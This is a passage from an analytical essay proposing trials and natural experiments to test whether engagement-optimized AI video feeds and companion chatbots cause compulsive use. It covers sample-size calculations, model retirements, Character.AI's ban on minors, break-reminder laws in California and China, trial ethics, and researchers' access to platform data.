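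In the proposed trial, researchers would ask participants several times a day, after the app stopped working, whether they felt an urge to open it and, separately, whether they missed it. They could also offer participants ten minutes of viewing in return for doing a dull typing task. If someone did the task night after night, having told a clinician that they wanted to quit, that would show more than sadness about losing the app.

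### What each position predicts

| Position | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized generation will be addictive | Tuning for time produces more confirmed cases, and the increase is larger for generated clips. Urges continue after access ends. | The increase is no larger for generated clips, and the margin of error excludes two extra cases per 100 users. |
| Addiction is the wrong diagnosis | Tuning for time raises viewing and questionnaire scores, but clinicians find few new cases that depression or another condition doesn't explain better. | Confirmed cases with serious impairment rise among people who were well at the start, and the cases last. |
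| The problem is self-control | Tuning for time pushes many people somewhat past their plans, whoever made the clips. Many of them want a limit, and it helps. | The extra viewing matches people's plans, or nearly all of it comes from a few people who override every limit. |

More than one position could be right. Optimizing content for time spent might keep most viewers watching ten minutes longer than they planned and also make 2% of viewers compulsive. The economists would then be right about the typical user, and those who expect addiction would be right about a minority.

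Another possible result is that feeds tuned to maximize time spent produce more cases of compulsive use, but the increase is the same for human-made and generated clips. Khraishi and colleagues, who made the comparison with heroin, would then be right that engagement optimization can cause compulsive use but wrong that generation makes it worse. Regulators would have little reason to treat generated feeds more strictly than TikTok.

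The prediction made by critics of the addiction label is the easiest to defend after the fact, since almost anyone who develops a problem will have had some earlier difficulty. Before the trial begins, the researchers should therefore measure depression, anxiety and attention problems and state which scores count as "well at the start".

### How many people the trial needs

By convention, researchers plan a trial to have 80% power at 5% significance. If the effect is as large as they assume, they will then have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, and if there is no effect, only a 5% chance of a false alarm. For an average effect of d standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is:

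n = 2 × 7.85 / d²

The 7.85 comes from the two conventions. For an effect of 0.02 SD, n is 15.7 / 0.0004, or about 39,000 per group. For a rise in the share of cases from p₁ to p₂, the formula is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If cases rise from 2% to 4%, n is 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 per group.

These two calculations can describe the same harm, since an average loss of 0.02 standard deviations can mean that 2% of users lose a full standard deviation. Researchers who compare averages need about 34 times as many people to detect that harm as researchers who can identify the cases.

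That saving depends on identifying them accurately. The questionnaire from the gaming example, which flags 90% of true cases and 5% of everyone else, would flag 6.7% of one group and 8.4% of the other. Detecting that smaller difference amid the false alarms would take about 3,800 people per group, so the interviews would cut the required sample by more than two thirds.

Detecting the interaction requires a larger trial because its estimate combines the uncertainty of four groups. The formula is the same, except that the brackets contain all four values of p(1 − p) and the interaction replaces p₂ − p₁.

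| What the trial should detect | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of 0.02 SD | 39,000 | 78,000 in two groups |
| Average effect of 0.06 SD, as when people left Facebook | 4,360 | 8,720 in two groups |
| Rise in cases from 2% to 4% | 1,140 | 2,280 in two groups |
| Interaction of 2 points (2% to 4%, against 2% to 6%) | 2,630 | 10,520 in four groups |
| Interaction of 1 point (2% to 4%, against 2% to 5%) | 9,820 | 39,280 in four groups |

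A trial would need to recruit about 15,000 people to detect a 2-point interaction, assuming 30% drop out. That is a large sample for a university but a small one for a company that runs A/B tests on millions of people. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people to find 625 participants. At that rate, the trial would have to screen about 190,000, though more people would presumably agree to try a free app than to give up ChatGPT.

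### Testing whether unpredictability matters

The main trial could show that a feed causes compulsive use without showing how. One popular explanation is that feeds, like slot machines, hold people by being unpredictable. *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, bases this claim on behavioral research into reward schedules, but researchers could test it directly on a feed.

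Suppose a model predicts how much each viewer would enjoy each clip, from 0 to 10. A steady feed would show only clips scored 5, and a random feed would mix equal numbers of clips scored 1 and 9. Both feeds average 5, so the comparison seems to hold quality fixed.

But viewers can swipe past bad clips. If they watch each good clip for 20 seconds and each bad one for two, the average second they watch on the random feed is worth about 8.3. They might then prefer the random feed just because it gives them better viewing.

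A third feed would solve this by showing the same clips worth 1 and 9 in strict alternation, so that viewers soon learned what was coming. They could skip the bad clips as easily as on the random feed, and only the predictability would differ.

If unpredictability is compelling in itself, people with the random feed should open the app more often and exceed their planned use by more than people with the alternating feed, without enjoying the clips more. If the two groups behave alike, the slot-machine explanation is probably wrong for video. The researchers could also check whether the time-tuned feeds in the main trial had become less predictable than the others, which would show whether optimizing for time spent makes feeds less predictable even when nobody intends it.

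Brain scans could add to this test but couldn't replace it. The researchers might scan some participants while they looked at the app's icon, before and after the six months. If the response grew only in people with time-tuned feeds, random assignment would rule out the objection that their brains had differed from the start. But a stronger response could mean only that they had come to enjoy the app. To interpret the scans, the researchers would have to check the logs and interviews to see whether the people with the strongest responses were also the ones who couldn't keep to their plans.

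### Outages and retired models

Until somebody runs such a trial, researchers can study events that cut off or limit people's access. Outages come closest to random assignment because they don't happen in response to how users feel. Researchers who were already surveying users daily could ask about urges during an outage.

The main problem with using outages as evidence is that they also interrupt whatever people were doing. Nadia, the hypothetical translator, might reload the page forty times because she has a deadline. Outages also tend to be too short to show whether an urge fades. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that some people felt distress when outages or service changes separated them from AI companions, but call this evidence circumstantial.

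In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's standard list of models when it introduced GPT-5. It restored access for paying users after protests, some from people attached to the old model's personality, according to *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026).

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms, including shutdowns, new filters and model changes. For 19 of the disruptions, it analyzes about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. Forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa serve as comparisons to account for unrelated trends. Language suggesting anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts increased immediately after a disruption, as did emotionally intense expressions of grief. Several of these increases were larger when a change removed something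 that had supported the relationship.

The main threat to this study is selection. Do and colleagues included a change only if it cut off access altogether or drew a documented negative reaction from users. That makes an average increase in distress much less surprising. They also measured forums rather than individuals, so some of the increase may have come from upset people who posted more often or had just joined.

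Grief is also different from compulsion, since people grieve for friends whose company they could always leave. To learn about compulsion from a model's retirement, researchers would need to know whether the people who missed it most had earlier tried and failed to use it less. Retirement may also rarely cut users off completely, because *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* describes users who worked to preserve their companions' memories and personalities.

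### Character.AI's limits for minors

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. It first limited them to two hours a day. The full ban took effect on November 25, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

In principle, researchers could compare users just under 18 with users just over 18, who should be alike in most other ways. If the ban relieved compulsive use, the younger group should have started sleeping better or falling behind less at school. If it only removed something they enjoyed, they might have been sad for a while and then found another hobby.

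The main problem is that the company may not know which users are 17. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes the company's age checks as weak and notes that young people could sign up with a false age. The teenagers most determined to continue would be the most likely to lie, and they would then appear in the data as adults. Others could move to a different chatbot. If the ban seemed to have little effect, we wouldn't know whether the chatbot had been harmless or the teenagers had kept using chatbots.

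Character.AI has since declared bankruptcy, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026), so researchers who want its logs may also have to find out who will control them and whether anyone will keep them.

### Laws that require breaks

California's SB 243 requires companies to give known minors a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation with a companion chatbot. The reminder must tell them to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, according to ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, as Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports.

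The law's effect is hard to isolate because it began only five weeks after Character.AI's ban, and because companies may have introduced the reminders nationwide, which would leave no state without them for comparison. The law's annual reports won't help much. They count referrals to crisis services and contain no personal information about users, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

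China's rules on humanlike AI services, which took effect on July 15, 2026, require a reminder about usage time after every two hours of continuous use. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, ties this reminder to signs of dependence. But in City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation of the rules, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the reminder applies to all users, and Just Security also says it applies regardless of age.

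The main problem with using China as evidence is that too much changed on the same day. The rules also forbid companies from making addiction a goal of the service, offering virtual partners to minors, or keeping a conversation going when a user asks to leave. If use fell in August, any of these changes could be the reason.

Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing how many people leave just before and just after the reminder appears, two hours into a session. Suppose 1,000 people are still chatting just before the reminder. If about 20 had been leaving each minute and 80 leave in the minute after it appears, the reminder probably caused about 60 departures, since no other rule applies at that moment. Researchers would then need to check how many of those 60 came back ten minutes later. People who open the app often but briefly would never see the reminder.

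Both laws allow a randomized experiment. SB 243 requires reminders "at least every three hours", so a company could randomly assign teenagers to reminders every one, two or three hours and still comply. Also asking the teenagers whether they had meant to stop by then would show whether the reminders helped them follow their own plans or just annoyed them.

### Ethics and stopping rules

In A/B tests, companies already assign people to feeds that might harm them, usually without clinicians checking on them. Some people will still object to doing this in a trial. In the proposed trial, researchers would tell participants that some versions are designed to keep them watching, let them leave at any time without losing pay, and give them someone to call.

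The first trial should exclude minors and people in crisis, even though they may be at the greatest risk. If it found harm in adults, a later trial with teenagers could test only protective changes. Researchers could recruit teenagers who already used a feed tuned for time spent and randomly move half to one tuned for later ratings, so nobody would receive a riskier product than before.

If a participant reported suicidal thoughts or serious harm, a clinician would contact them and could end their access. The analysis would still include them, because excluding them would undercount serious harm.

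An independent board would check the results for whole groups after two and four months. Each check is another chance for a false alarm. With five checks at the usual 5% threshold, a trial of two identical products would show a false difference about 14% of the time. The board should therefore require much stronger evidence to stop the trial early, such as a difference in confirmed cases that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 trials. It could still stop sooner over a few suicide attempts, but never over a rise in minutes watched.

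Ending the trial also carries risks. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reported that, before Character.AI's ban, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that children who detached from a companion too quickly might be vulnerable to self-harm. Do and colleagues describe an experiment in which advance warning reduced people's sense of loss when an immersive AI interaction ended, especially among those who were more attached.

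For a video feed, two weeks' notice would probably be enough. In a chatbot trial, participants should also be able to keep their conversations and reduce their use gradually. This would make craving harder to measure, but that is an acceptable tradeoff.

### Getting the data

The Centre for Future Generations calls the lack of clear results on social media "a measurement problem, not an evidence gap". It argues that average screen time lumps together very different people and products, and that only companies have the detailed long-term records of individuals that would show who is harmed. It wants AI laws to require access for independent researchers from the start.

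The point about averages is right, as the sample sizes above show. But we would also expect small average effects if there were little harm. Better data should let researchers tell which explanation is correct, and people who ask for it should be prepared for either answer.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the most important existing route to platforms' internal data. It lets approved researchers request data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to study risks to society, including harm to mental well-being. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure. A national regulator decides on each request, and the platform can ask for changes if disclosure would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

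The threshold would leave out many companion apps. Character.AI had about 3.5 million daily visitors worldwide in 2024, according to Do and colleagues, so the app was probably well below the threshold. Researchers would still need to ask some of the same users, with their consent, what they had intended.

Researchers can collect some data without a company's help, as Zhao and colleagues did with their browser extension. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) studied what 3,363 young Americans typed into chatbot apps on phones with parental monitoring software. Such records show what children write when no researcher is watching, but they cover only families who chose the software, and they can't show what the company had trained the chatbot to do.

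Article 40 gives researchers access to data but doesn't oblige a platform to run an experiment. Regulators could create an experiment when they order a company to change its product. If the European Commission confirms its findings against TikTok, it could require the company to disable infinite scroll for a randomly chosen group of users first, and to ask both that group and the remaining users, before and after the change, how long they had meant to watch.
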